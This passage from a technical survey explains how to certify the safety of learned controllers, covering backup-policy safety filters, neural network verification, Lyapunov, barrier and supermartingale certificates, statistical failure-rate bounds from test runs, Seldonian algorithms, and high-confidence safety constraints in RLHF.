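$$h(x) = \min\Big\{ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h_S\big(\Phi(x,t)\big),\; h_B\big(\Phi(x,T)\big) \Big\},$$

where $\Phi(x,t)$ is the simulated state after $t$ seconds and $h_B$ is positive inside the base set. The projection layer applies a barrier rule at each simulated moment. In a recoverable state, the backup policy's own action always satisfies these rules, so the layer never runs out of options.

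The safety theorem holds for any task network, trained or not. If every starting state is recoverable, the system stays within its safety limits at every control step, and also between steps if the control rate is high enough. The recovery network needs no separate verification because the simulation tests its behavior from the current state. A poorly trained recovery network would make the recoverable set smaller, but the guarantee would still hold.

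The theorem assumes a known, deterministic model that is linear in the action. It also requires the barrier rules to hold at every moment of the recovery, but the software checks them at only a finite number of moments and solves the projection only to a numerical tolerance. The derivation also assumes that the recovery varies smoothly with its starting state, which may fail where control passes from the network to the linear controller.

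Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two tasks whose target paths deliberately broke the safety limits. In the first, the target path swung 2.5 m to each side of a lane, but the simulated vehicle, which had three state dimensions, had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre. In the second, the target path was a loop that peaked at 3.5 m, but the drone, which had ten state dimensions, had to stay under a ceiling of 3 m. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy. The table shows the typical distance from the target path and the share of episodes without a violation. CBF-RL trains with a conventional barrier filter.

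| Method | Lane: error | Lane: safe | Drone: error | Drone: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL with hand-designed recovery | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Lagrangian method | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
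| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

In the lane task, the small penalty and the Lagrangian method matched the accuracy of PS2-RL only by leaving the lane. MPS also had violations, although it simulates recoveries as PS2-RL does. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between its policies caused these violations. Another possible reason is that every method started from states chosen for PS2-RL, and the recovery policy in MPS may not have been able to recover from all of them.

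Much of the improvement comes from learning the recovery, which raised the recoverable share of the drone's task-relevant states from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling. In a separate lane test with a 3-second horizon, the recoverable set at one speed covered 98% of the largest invariant set computed by reachability analysis. This comparison was feasible only because the vehicle's state has only three dimensions.

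As with the hovercraft, safety depends on the projection. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from a trained drone policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, because the task network had learned to rely on the layer to correct its actions. When they added the layer to a policy that had trained without it, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% lower when the policy had trained with the layer.

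On a single graphics processor, the drone's recovery policy took 40 minutes to train and its task policy about 13 hours. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20-millisecond control interval. The computation needed to simulate a recovery grows roughly with the cube of the number of state dimensions, rather than exponentially. All the results come from simulations that matched the model exactly, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

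### When the dynamics have to be learned

If the equations of motion are unknown, a simulated recovery is only a prediction, so the filter needs an estimate of the possible error. The recovery-based filter of Goodall and Belardinelli gets this estimate from Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict the next change in the state as a mean and a variance, with a larger variance where they have little data. Simulating the backup policy then produces a sequence of ellipsoids instead of a single path. The filter accepts an action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

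Suppose the allowed risk per decision is $\varepsilon_t = 0.00001$, which corresponds to 4.26 standard deviations. If the predicted position is 0.80 m with a standard deviation of 0.04 m, the ellipsoid reaches 0.97 m and stops short of a wall at 1 m. With a standard deviation of 0.05 m, it reaches 1.01 m, so the backup policy takes over. As the agent collects data, the ellipsoids shrink and the filter intervenes less.

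The multiplier of 4.26 covers only one limit at one step. With a wall on each side and a recovery of 20 steps, the risk of crossing either wall at some step could be up to 40 times as high. To keep the total risk at $\varepsilon_t$, an engineer should compute the multiplier from $\varepsilon_t/40$, which raises it to about 5.03.

Using a Gaussian process instead of exact equations requires several assumptions. The true dynamics must be smooth, and with high probability the model's errors must stay within a known multiple of its predicted uncertainty. The distribution of predicted states must also stay close to Gaussian throughout the recovery. The software uses an approximate Gaussian process because the computing time of an exact one grows with the cube of the number of data points, so these conditions must hold for the approximation. The designer must still supply a backup policy and its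 invariant set, which usually requires at least a rough model of the system.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the filter on ten simulated tasks. By the end of training, it had no violations in any of them, while the theoretical lower bounds on the probability of safety ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. An engineer would therefore need to collect enough data safely before relying on the guarantee.

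The hardest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 observed variables. The filter overrode the learned policy at every step, so the robot earned the 1,000 points available for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance in practice depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the verified invariant set. It remains an open problem to verify a large enough set for systems that, like this robot, make and break contact with the ground.

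## Proving that a trained neural network policy is safe

A safety filter protects a system regardless of which action its learned policy outputs. To show that a policy is safe without a filter, or that it completes its task, an engineer has to analyse the network itself. A verifier does this by computing bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in a region, rather than testing inputs one at a time.

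### Bounding a network over a region

Suppose a cart is $x$ metres from a dock, with $x$ between 0 and 1, and a very small network decides how far the cart moves towards the dock in the next step:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and stays at 0.5 beyond that, so the true range is 0 to 0.5. An engineer who did not know this might want to prove that the cart never moves more than 0.6 m in one step.

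Interval arithmetic finds the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. These limits are correct but too wide to prove the claim. The difference could reach 1 only if $x = 1$ in the first term and $x \le 0.5$ in the second, which no single input can satisfy.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by writing the limits as functions of $x$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $\ell$ to a positive number $h$, then

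$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h}{h - \ell}(z - \ell) \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The first ReLU in the example never has a negative input, so it equals $x$ exactly. The input of the second ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is $0.5x$. With $\alpha = 0$ its lower line is 0, and subtraction gives

$$0.5x \le u \le x.$$

The lower limit on $u$ is now 0, which is exact, but the upper limit is still 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the lower line is $x - 0.5$ and the upper limit on $u$ falls to 0.5, which proves the claim. The verifier can search for good values of $\alpha$.

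In larger networks, the verifier may be unable to prove safety with any choice of slopes. Branch and bound then splits the region and computes new bounds on each piece. If the verifier splits the region in the example at $x = 0.5$, the second ReLU is always 0 on the left, where $u = x$, and always active on the right, where $u = 0.5$. The linear bounds on each piece then equal the network's output exactly.

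Li and colleagues describe a typical run in three stages.

1. The verifier looks for a counterexample by following the gradient from many starting points.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds once for the whole region.
3. If these are inconclusive, it splits the region repeatedly until it has proved the property on every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

One pass of bound propagation takes about as long as one gradient computation in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces in parallel. Where the verifier splits a piece also matters. It can halve the longest side or the side along which the linear bound changes most.

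Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers check directly whether any input satisfies the formula "$0 \le x \le 1$ and $u > 0.6$". A solver can check each state of the second ReLU separately. If the ReLU is inactive, then $x \le 0.5$ and $u = x$, so $u \le 0.5$. If it is active, then $u = 0.5$. Both cases contradict $u > 0.6$, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the claim is true. With $N$ undecided ReLUs there may be $2^N$ cases, and this kind of verification is NP-complete.

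Some solvers also handle functions such as cosines, but only up to a tolerance $\delta$. If such a solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds. If it returns "$\delta$-satisfiable", only a slightly relaxed version of the formula is known to have a solution, so the property may or may not hold.

### From one action to a whole run

Proving that the cart reaches the dock takes more than a limit on one action. A verifier could compute the region of possible next positions, use it as the next input region, and repeat, but each region is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next. A certificate function avoids this by reducing a claim about a whole run to a condition on a single step.

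For reaching a goal, the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function. It is a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that falls by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ at every step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x_t).$$

For the cart, $x_{t+1} = x_t - u$, and the distance can serve as $V$. The bounds $0.5x \le u \le x$ give $0 \le x_{t+1} \le 0.5x_t$, so the cart at least halves its distance at every step and never passes the dock. If it starts 1 m away, it is within 1 mm of the dock after ten steps. This proof needs no splitting, whereas the interval limits do not rule out the cart moving away from the dock.

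In most systems, a state can leave the box that the verifier checks even while $V$ falls. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the states in the box with $V(x) < \rho$, for some threshold $\rho$. The verifier checks that from each of these states, $V$ falls sufficiently and the next state is inside the box, so the system can never leave the certified set. In continuous time, the check usually omits a small area around the goal, so it proves that the system reaches this area and stays there.

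The condition can also allow for an inaccurate model. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) treats model error as a disturbance of known maximum size and requires $V$ to fall for every such disturbance. If the cart's wheels slip so that it covers between 90% and 100% of the commanded distance, then $x_{t+1} \le x_t - 0.9 \times 0.5x_t = 0.55x_t$, and the certificate still holds with $\kappa = 0.45$. Wei and colleagues point out that the guarantee is only as strong as the bound on the model error.

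### Neural barrier functions

For avoidance, the certificate is a barrier function like those in the previous section. A neural network can represent barriers of almost any shape, but the barrier rule contains the network's gradient, so a verifier has to bound the gradient as well as the output.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this by extending linear bounds to the derivative of each layer and to the products of these derivatives. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in higher dimensions, and splits those where the result is inconclusive. The table compares it with dReal, an SMT solver with a tolerance, on networks with smooth activation functions. Each row is a different control problem, and the last two have no dReal result.

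| Neurons in hidden layers | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | n/a |

Four of the networks are the same size, but the slowest of them took more than 1,000 times as long to verify as the fastest, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to verification time. Vertovec and colleagues found that the method splits most where the barrier or its safety condition is close to zero, so a barrier that meets its conditions with a wide margin is faster to verify.

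An assessor should check whether such a result covers the trained policy's own actions or only shows that an allowed action exists. Vertovec and colleagues prove that every state inside the barrier has at least one action that satisfies the rule, so a safety filter that uses this barrier will always find an allowed action. They do not prove that a particular trained policy chooses one. To prove that, the verifier has to check the rule with the policy's own action.

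### Random systems and supermartingales

When unbounded random disturbances rule out absolute safety, a supermartingale can still bound the probability of failure. This is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value:

$$\Pr(\text{the system ever fails} \mid x_0) \le V(x_0).$$

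This holds because the average of $V$ over many runs from the same state $x_0$, each stopped if it fails, can never exceed its starting value $V(x_0)$. $V$ is at least 1 in each failed run and at least 0 in the others, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed $V(x_0)$.

Suppose a robot on a platform is at position 0, 1, 2 or 3. Position 0 is a dock where it stays, and position 3 is over the edge. From positions 1 and 2, it moves one place towards the dock with probability 2/3, and the wind pushes it one place towards the edge with probability 1/3. Let $V$ be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at the four positions. From position 1, the average next value of $V$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$, which is below 1/3. From position 2, it is 5/9, which is below 2/3. $V$ is therefore a valid certificate that a robot starting at position 1 falls with probability at most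 1/3.

A better certificate has the values 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 1, which stay constant on average. It lowers the bound to 1/7, the true probability. A valid supermartingale can thus give a bound that is much too high, and one that starts at 1 or more shows only that the probability is at most 1.

Reinforcement learning already produces a value function, which is a function of the state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward turns it into a certificate. The certificate shows that, with probability 1, if the system visits set $A$ infinitely often, it also visits set $B$ infinitely often. For instance, a robot whose battery keeps running low ($A$) must keep returning to a charger ($B$). The certificate $W$ is non-negative. On average, it falls by at least a fixed amount in $A$ outside $B$, and it may rise only in $B$.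 Since $W$ can't fall forever, the robot can't keep running low without also returning to the charger.

The reward is 1 for each step in $B$, or in a state from which the system will never visit $A$ or $B$ again, and 0 otherwise. With discount factor $\gamma$ and value function $V^\pi$, the certificate is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} - V^\pi(s).$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot stays at the charger once it arrives, the value is 10 at the charger, 9 one step away and 8.1 two steps away. The certificate at these positions is therefore 0, 1 and 1.9, and it falls as the robot approaches.

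The theorem assumes that the policy already achieves the task with probability 1, so a learned value function supplies only a candidate certificate, which a verifier must check. The theorem also assumes a limit $H$ on the expected time from $A$ to a rewarded state, and guarantees that $W$ falls on average by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 100$, that is only about 0.000003, so even a small error in the learned value function could invalidate the certificate.

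Abate and colleagues also give a second reward that depends only on the task, so the designer does not need to know which states the policy never leaves. They tested both rewards on finite grid worlds, where they could calculate the values by solving equations. The theorems also cover continuous states, but they did not test neural value functions.

### The loop of learner and verifier

Engineers usually train a certificate network on sampled states, so the first version often violates the certificate conditions somewhere between the samples. Counterexample-guided training uses these violations to retrain the network. The learner trains until no sample violates the conditions, and the verifier then searches the whole region. If it finds a violation, the learner adds nearby states to the training data and trains again.

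*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to a simulated 12 kg spacecraft that must dock with another. The state of the 12 kg spacecraft is its position and velocity in two dimensions. Its speed limit rises from 0.2 m/s at the target to about 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m.

They first trained controllers of seven sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs of each. All but the smallest docked in at least 99% of runs, but compliance with the speed limit varied erratically from one size to another. Controllers with two hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 200 neurons were safe in 30%, 5%, 100% and 92% of runs, respectively. The larger controllers also took at least 50 steps to dock on average, so a verifier that analysed a whole run directly would need about 50 copies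 of the network.

For the proof, Mandal and colleagues trained a new controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and a certificate network $V$ with two layers of 30. $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every unsafe state. Whenever the spacecraft is outside the goal and $V \le 1$, $V$ falls by at least $10^{-7}$ at the next step. The spacecraft therefore cannot enter an unsafe state and must eventually dock.

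The standard version of this method produced a verified certificate in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, but two changes to the method helped.

- **Fixed values.** A wrapper around the certificate network sets $V$ to −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network has to learn only the values in between. This extended the certified starting square to 3 m on each side of the target.
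- **Stages.** The first controller and certificate cover a small area around the target. Each later pair only has to bring the spacecraft into the area that the previous pair covers. A chain of five pairs covered 11 m on each side and took just over nine hours.

The proof guarantees docking but gives no useful deadline, because at $10^{-7}$ per step, $V$ could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. It also applies only to a linearised model of the orbit without disturbances, and only to the states at the time steps.

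### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network that satisfies its conditions everywhere can still be hard to verify if the computed bounds are too loose. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the training objective, which is possible because they have gradients with respect to the network's weights. For the cart, ordinary training would penalise any sampled $x$ at which $u < 0.5x$. Certified training instead raises the computed lower bound on $u - 0.5x$ over each piece of the region until every such bound is at least zero. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, certified training produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

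*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) applies the same approach to a drone with ten state variables. Training the controller and certificate together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The certified region extends 10 m in each direction from the centre and covers speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees.

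Harapanahalli and colleagues prove contraction, which means that any two trajectories of the controlled system approach each other exponentially. Their check involves a 10 by 10 matrix whose entries are known only to lie within intervals. Testing every combination of upper and lower limits would require $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$, but an older theorem lets them reduce this to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With 20 state variables, the reduced number would be about a million.

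The result is useful for following a planned path. At the certified rate, the drone's distance from its path halves about every seven seconds under a learned measure, which can differ from ordinary distance. Given the limits on that measure, the ordinary distance could grow to about seven times its initial value before it shrinks, so a planner has to leave room for that.

The proof also assumes, without showing, that the trajectories stay inside the certified region. In simulation, some of them left the region before returning. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave this problem and limits on the control inputs to future work. Until both are addressed, the certificate does not prove that the drone avoids obstacles.

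### Certificates written by language models

A certificate can come from an untrusted source as long as a reliable checker accepts it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a certificate as a formula and, where the system needs one, a control policy. Software turns the requirements into separate mathematical statements. SMT solvers try to prove most of these, with a limit of 30 seconds each. The remaining statements go to a language model that writes proofs for Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every step. The model cannot alter the statements it is given to prove.

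In one example, a system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and a simple policy. At the start, $W$ is at least $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. The nearest unsafe point is about 1.83 from the origin, so $W$ is below −2.3 throughout the disc. SMT solvers proved both bounds and confirmed that the policy stays within the control limits.

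The last requirement is that $W$ rises wherever it equals zero, so that the system cannot cross the boundary. This requirement contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded and showed that $W$ rises there at a rate of at least 0.3.

The complete LLM2Cert method verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 57 using SMT solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone. At least one of five earlier methods could handle 51 problems. Together, those methods verified 19 of the 51 under their own conditions, some of which allowed a tolerance or ignored a small area around the goal. Only 11 of the 19 passed under the exact conditions, while LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51.

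The policies in these problems are short formulas, while a trained network is a formula with thousands of terms. These results therefore do not show that the method can verify networks trained by reinforcement learning.

### Altered observations

All the proofs so far assume that the policy observes the true state. A certificate of robustness to altered observations must state which observations an attacker or faulty sensor can change, how much they can change, and what return the policy still achieves.

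Suppose the cart's distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m at each step, and the reward after each step is minus the remaining distance. From 1 m, the first reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1 m, and the network moves the cart 0.5 m for any reading in that range. The second reading lies between 0.4 and 0.6 m, so the cart moves between 0.4 and 0.5 m and stops at most 0.1 m short of the dock. Its return over the two steps is −0.5 with correct readings and at least −0.6 with any allowed errors.

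Many robustness certificates show only that a small change in the observation cannot change the action in a given state, or can change it only slightly. To obtain a guaranteed return, a verifier also has to trace the effects of such changes through the equations of motion, and the range of possible states may widen at every step.

Another approach is to bound the output of a learned value network, as Everett and colleagues do when they choose the action with the best worst-case value. The bound applies to the network's estimate of the return, so the actual return can fall below it if the estimate is wrong.

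Training can make these proofs easier. Adversarial training uses individual altered observations, so the policy may remain vulnerable to other attacks. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues instead pass the whole set of possible observations through the network and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. For the cart, readings from 0.4 to 0.6 m produce actions from 0.4 to 0.5 m, so the penalty would apply to a width of 0.1 m. A policy that always took the same action would have no penalty but would be useless, so the method has to balance robustness against performance. Wendl and colleagues could verify the resulting policies for perturbations up to nine times as large as for policies trained with standard reinforcement learning.

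### Where the cost grows

As in reachability analysis, the main obstacle is the number of state variables. Wei and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of boxes their method must examine grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With the simplest of their bounds, doubling the precision may multiply the number of boxes by $2^n$ for $n$ state variables, which is a factor of 4 for a two-variable system and 1,024 for the ten-variable drone.

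Better bounds can delay this growth. If a verifier uses only a limit on how steep a function is, its error on a box shrinks in proportion to the width of the box. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, the error shrinks with the square of the width. Wei and colleagues use networks designed to have explicit limits on curvature. This makes the networks less expressive, which is acceptable only if they can still represent a good policy and certificate.

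For some systems, a safety proof requires a better model as well as more computing power. A proof about the closed loop needs equations for everything that happens between one action and the next. If the policy acts on camera images, these equations must describe how each state produces an image in every kind of light and weather that the claim covers. For robots that make and break contact with the ground, small errors in the contact model can lead to very different motions. A proof about such a model applies to the real machine only if the model's error is bounded.

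## Bounding the failure rate from test runs

An engineer who has no trustworthy equations of motion can't use proofs that depend on them. For example, the engineer may only be able to run and watch a policy that acts on camera images. Test runs can still support a weaker certificate, which bounds how often the policy fails under the test conditions but doesn't rule out failure from any particular state.

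### Runs without a failure

Suppose a frozen policy fails in each run with unknown probability $p$, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show that $p$ is below a target $p_0$, the engineer chooses $n$ so that a policy with failure rate $p_0$ would rarely get through:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{p_0}.$$

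At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. As a rule of thumb, $n$ runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below $3/n$. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the formula to cars. Human drivers cause roughly one fatal accident per 250 million km, so an automated fleet would have to drive about 750 million km without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

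Some engineers use far fewer runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above requires 22, so the figure of 14 must depend on further assumptions about how the system fails.

A test plan can also allow failures. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes the general calculation, in which the bound is the largest failure rate $p$ at which $n$ runs would still have probability $\alpha$ of producing $k$ or fewer failures. With one failure allowed, a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 runs.

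The number of runs needed also depends on the inequality used. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a stopping rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity. The one-sided form of this inequality would require about 1.5 million runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, or 500 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

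### What the confidence refers to

A confidence of 95% means that a policy with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a policy that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. If a supplier submits 100 policies that all fail at least this often, up to five will pass on average, and all of those will be unsafe.

How likely a policy is to be good after passing the test depends on how likely it was to be good beforehand. Suppose half of the policies that reach the test never fail and the other half fail on average once in 1,000 runs. After 2,995 clean runs, a policy is good with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05) \approx 95\%$. If only 1% were good to begin with, the probability is about 17%.

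Engineers rarely know these starting probabilities in full, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 75% probability that the system meets a strict design goal, and the calculation uses the least favorable distribution consistent with them.

### Certifying a threshold or region

Sometimes an engineer needs a number rather than a pass-or-fail result, such as how much clearance a drone's route planner should leave around obstacles. The engineer can fly the drone $N$ times, record the largest deviation from the planned path in each flight, and set the clearance to the largest value recorded.

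The scenario approach bounds the probability $\varepsilon$ that a new flight will exceed this clearance, even though the same flights determined the clearance. For a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers, the bound holds with confidence $1-\alpha$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \alpha.$$

With one adjustable number, this is the zero-failure formula, so 2,995 flights give $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at 95% confidence. If the engineer chooses separate horizontal and vertical clearances, $d$ is 2 and the required number of flights rises to about 4,740. Each extra adjustable number raises the required number of flights as much as allowing one more failure would.

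Counting parameters would give a useless bound for a large neural network. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a version of the bound that instead counts the fewest samples that would have produced the same design on their own. For the single clearance, that number is one, because the flight with the largest deviation determines it. The paper also bounds the risk of breaking requirements that the design ignored, such as arriving on time, by adding to the count the samples that broke them.

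Their theorem applies only if adding a sample that the design already handles leaves the design unchanged. The clearance has this property, but a network trained by gradient descent usually changes with every additional run. The approach is therefore better suited to setting thresholds and regions for a frozen policy than to training the policy.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking the scores of $n$ calibration runs. The engineer chooses an acceptable miss rate $\varepsilon$ and uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$-th smallest score as the threshold. If the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any rank, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With 99 flights scored by deviation and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the threshold, used as the clearance, is the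 95th smallest deviation.

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. In about 5% of them, more than 9% of new flights would exceed the clearance. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of new flights will exceed it, the engineer should use the 98th smallest deviation instead.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) prove in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that each method can recover standard guarantees of the other. A common mistake is to choose the conformal miss rate after seeing the data. Dietrich and colleagues found this error in earlier work and derived a correction that covers every possible number of failures. After 2,995 runs without a failure, the corrected conformal bound on the failure rate is about 0.0037, compared with 0.001 from the direct calculation.

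The calibration runs must also match what the guarantee claims. In *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a power-grid frequency controller decides during operation which moments to certify. The paper therefore scores each run by its worst error over the entire run, so that the guarantee covers whichever moments the controller picks. Overlapping stretches of one run do not count as separate samples.

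*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) calibrates on whole policies instead. It bounds the rate at which a certifier approves unsafe policies (the "false-go" rate) if the new policy comes from the same distribution as the calibration policies. A policy that an engineer has picked for its high score may not come from that distribution.

### Probably approximately safe policies

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, by Prashant and Easwaran, combines the scenario approach with further training. They trained policies from images on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and making a four-legged robot walk (Ant). The method has four steps.

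1. Record 1,000 runs of the trained policy and label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Compress the images into a small set of features with a neural network, and fit a strict and a lenient barrier function to those features.
3. Continue training from starting states that are likely to lead into the region between the two barriers, where safety is uncertain.
4. Repeat the first two steps to obtain new bounds.

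The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe run, at a stated confidence of 99.9%.

| Task | Before further training | After targeted training | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| CartPole | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

Targeted training narrowed the bounds and earned more reward than ordinary training. But even the best result allows up to 15% of runs to be unsafe, far above the rates that safety-critical uses require.

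The published bounds may also be too low. For a barrier with one parameter and no violations in 1,000 runs, Prashant and Easwaran's formula gives a bound of zero, but the theorem they derive it from gives about 0.007.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes

A learning algorithm can include the test. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm $a$ Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if

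$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the training data and $g$ measures undesirable behavior, with positive values unacceptable. A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose one candidate that seems likely to pass, and the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's $g$. If the bound is at most zero, it releases the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and the existing policy stays in use.

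The approach was tested on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, where a new policy was unacceptable if it made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often proposed such policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule of thumb, 200 trials without an error show only that its error rate is below 1.5%.

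The data in such problems usually come from the existing policy, so the algorithm has to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy picks an action with probability 0.5 at each step and the new one with probability 0.9. A two-step run that uses this action twice gets a weight of $(0.9/0.5)^2 = 3.24$. A 20-step run that uses it every time gets a weight of about 127,000, but occurs only about once in a million runs under the old policy. Long runs and large policy changes therefore require enormous amounts of data.

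*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared three ways to turn weighted returns into a lower bound on performance. A concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, needed 900 runs to improve a policy for a simulated car on a hill. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, could do so with as few as 50, but its guarantee is approximate. The measured error rates on this task were below 0.6%, while the allowed rate was 5%.

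### Language models under a safety constraint

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the Seldonian approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a response is the action. They trained one network to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, both from human comparisons of responses. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, maximises helpfulness while keeping the expected harmfulness score below a threshold $\tau$.

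During training, the algorithm adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average harmfulness score, so that the candidate is likely to pass the later safety test. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the average score for prompts held back from training.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This result puts the error rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the training sets were resampled from the same data. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the trials did not show how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

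A second experiment used one training run per threshold. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, which ranged from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the guarantee, missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

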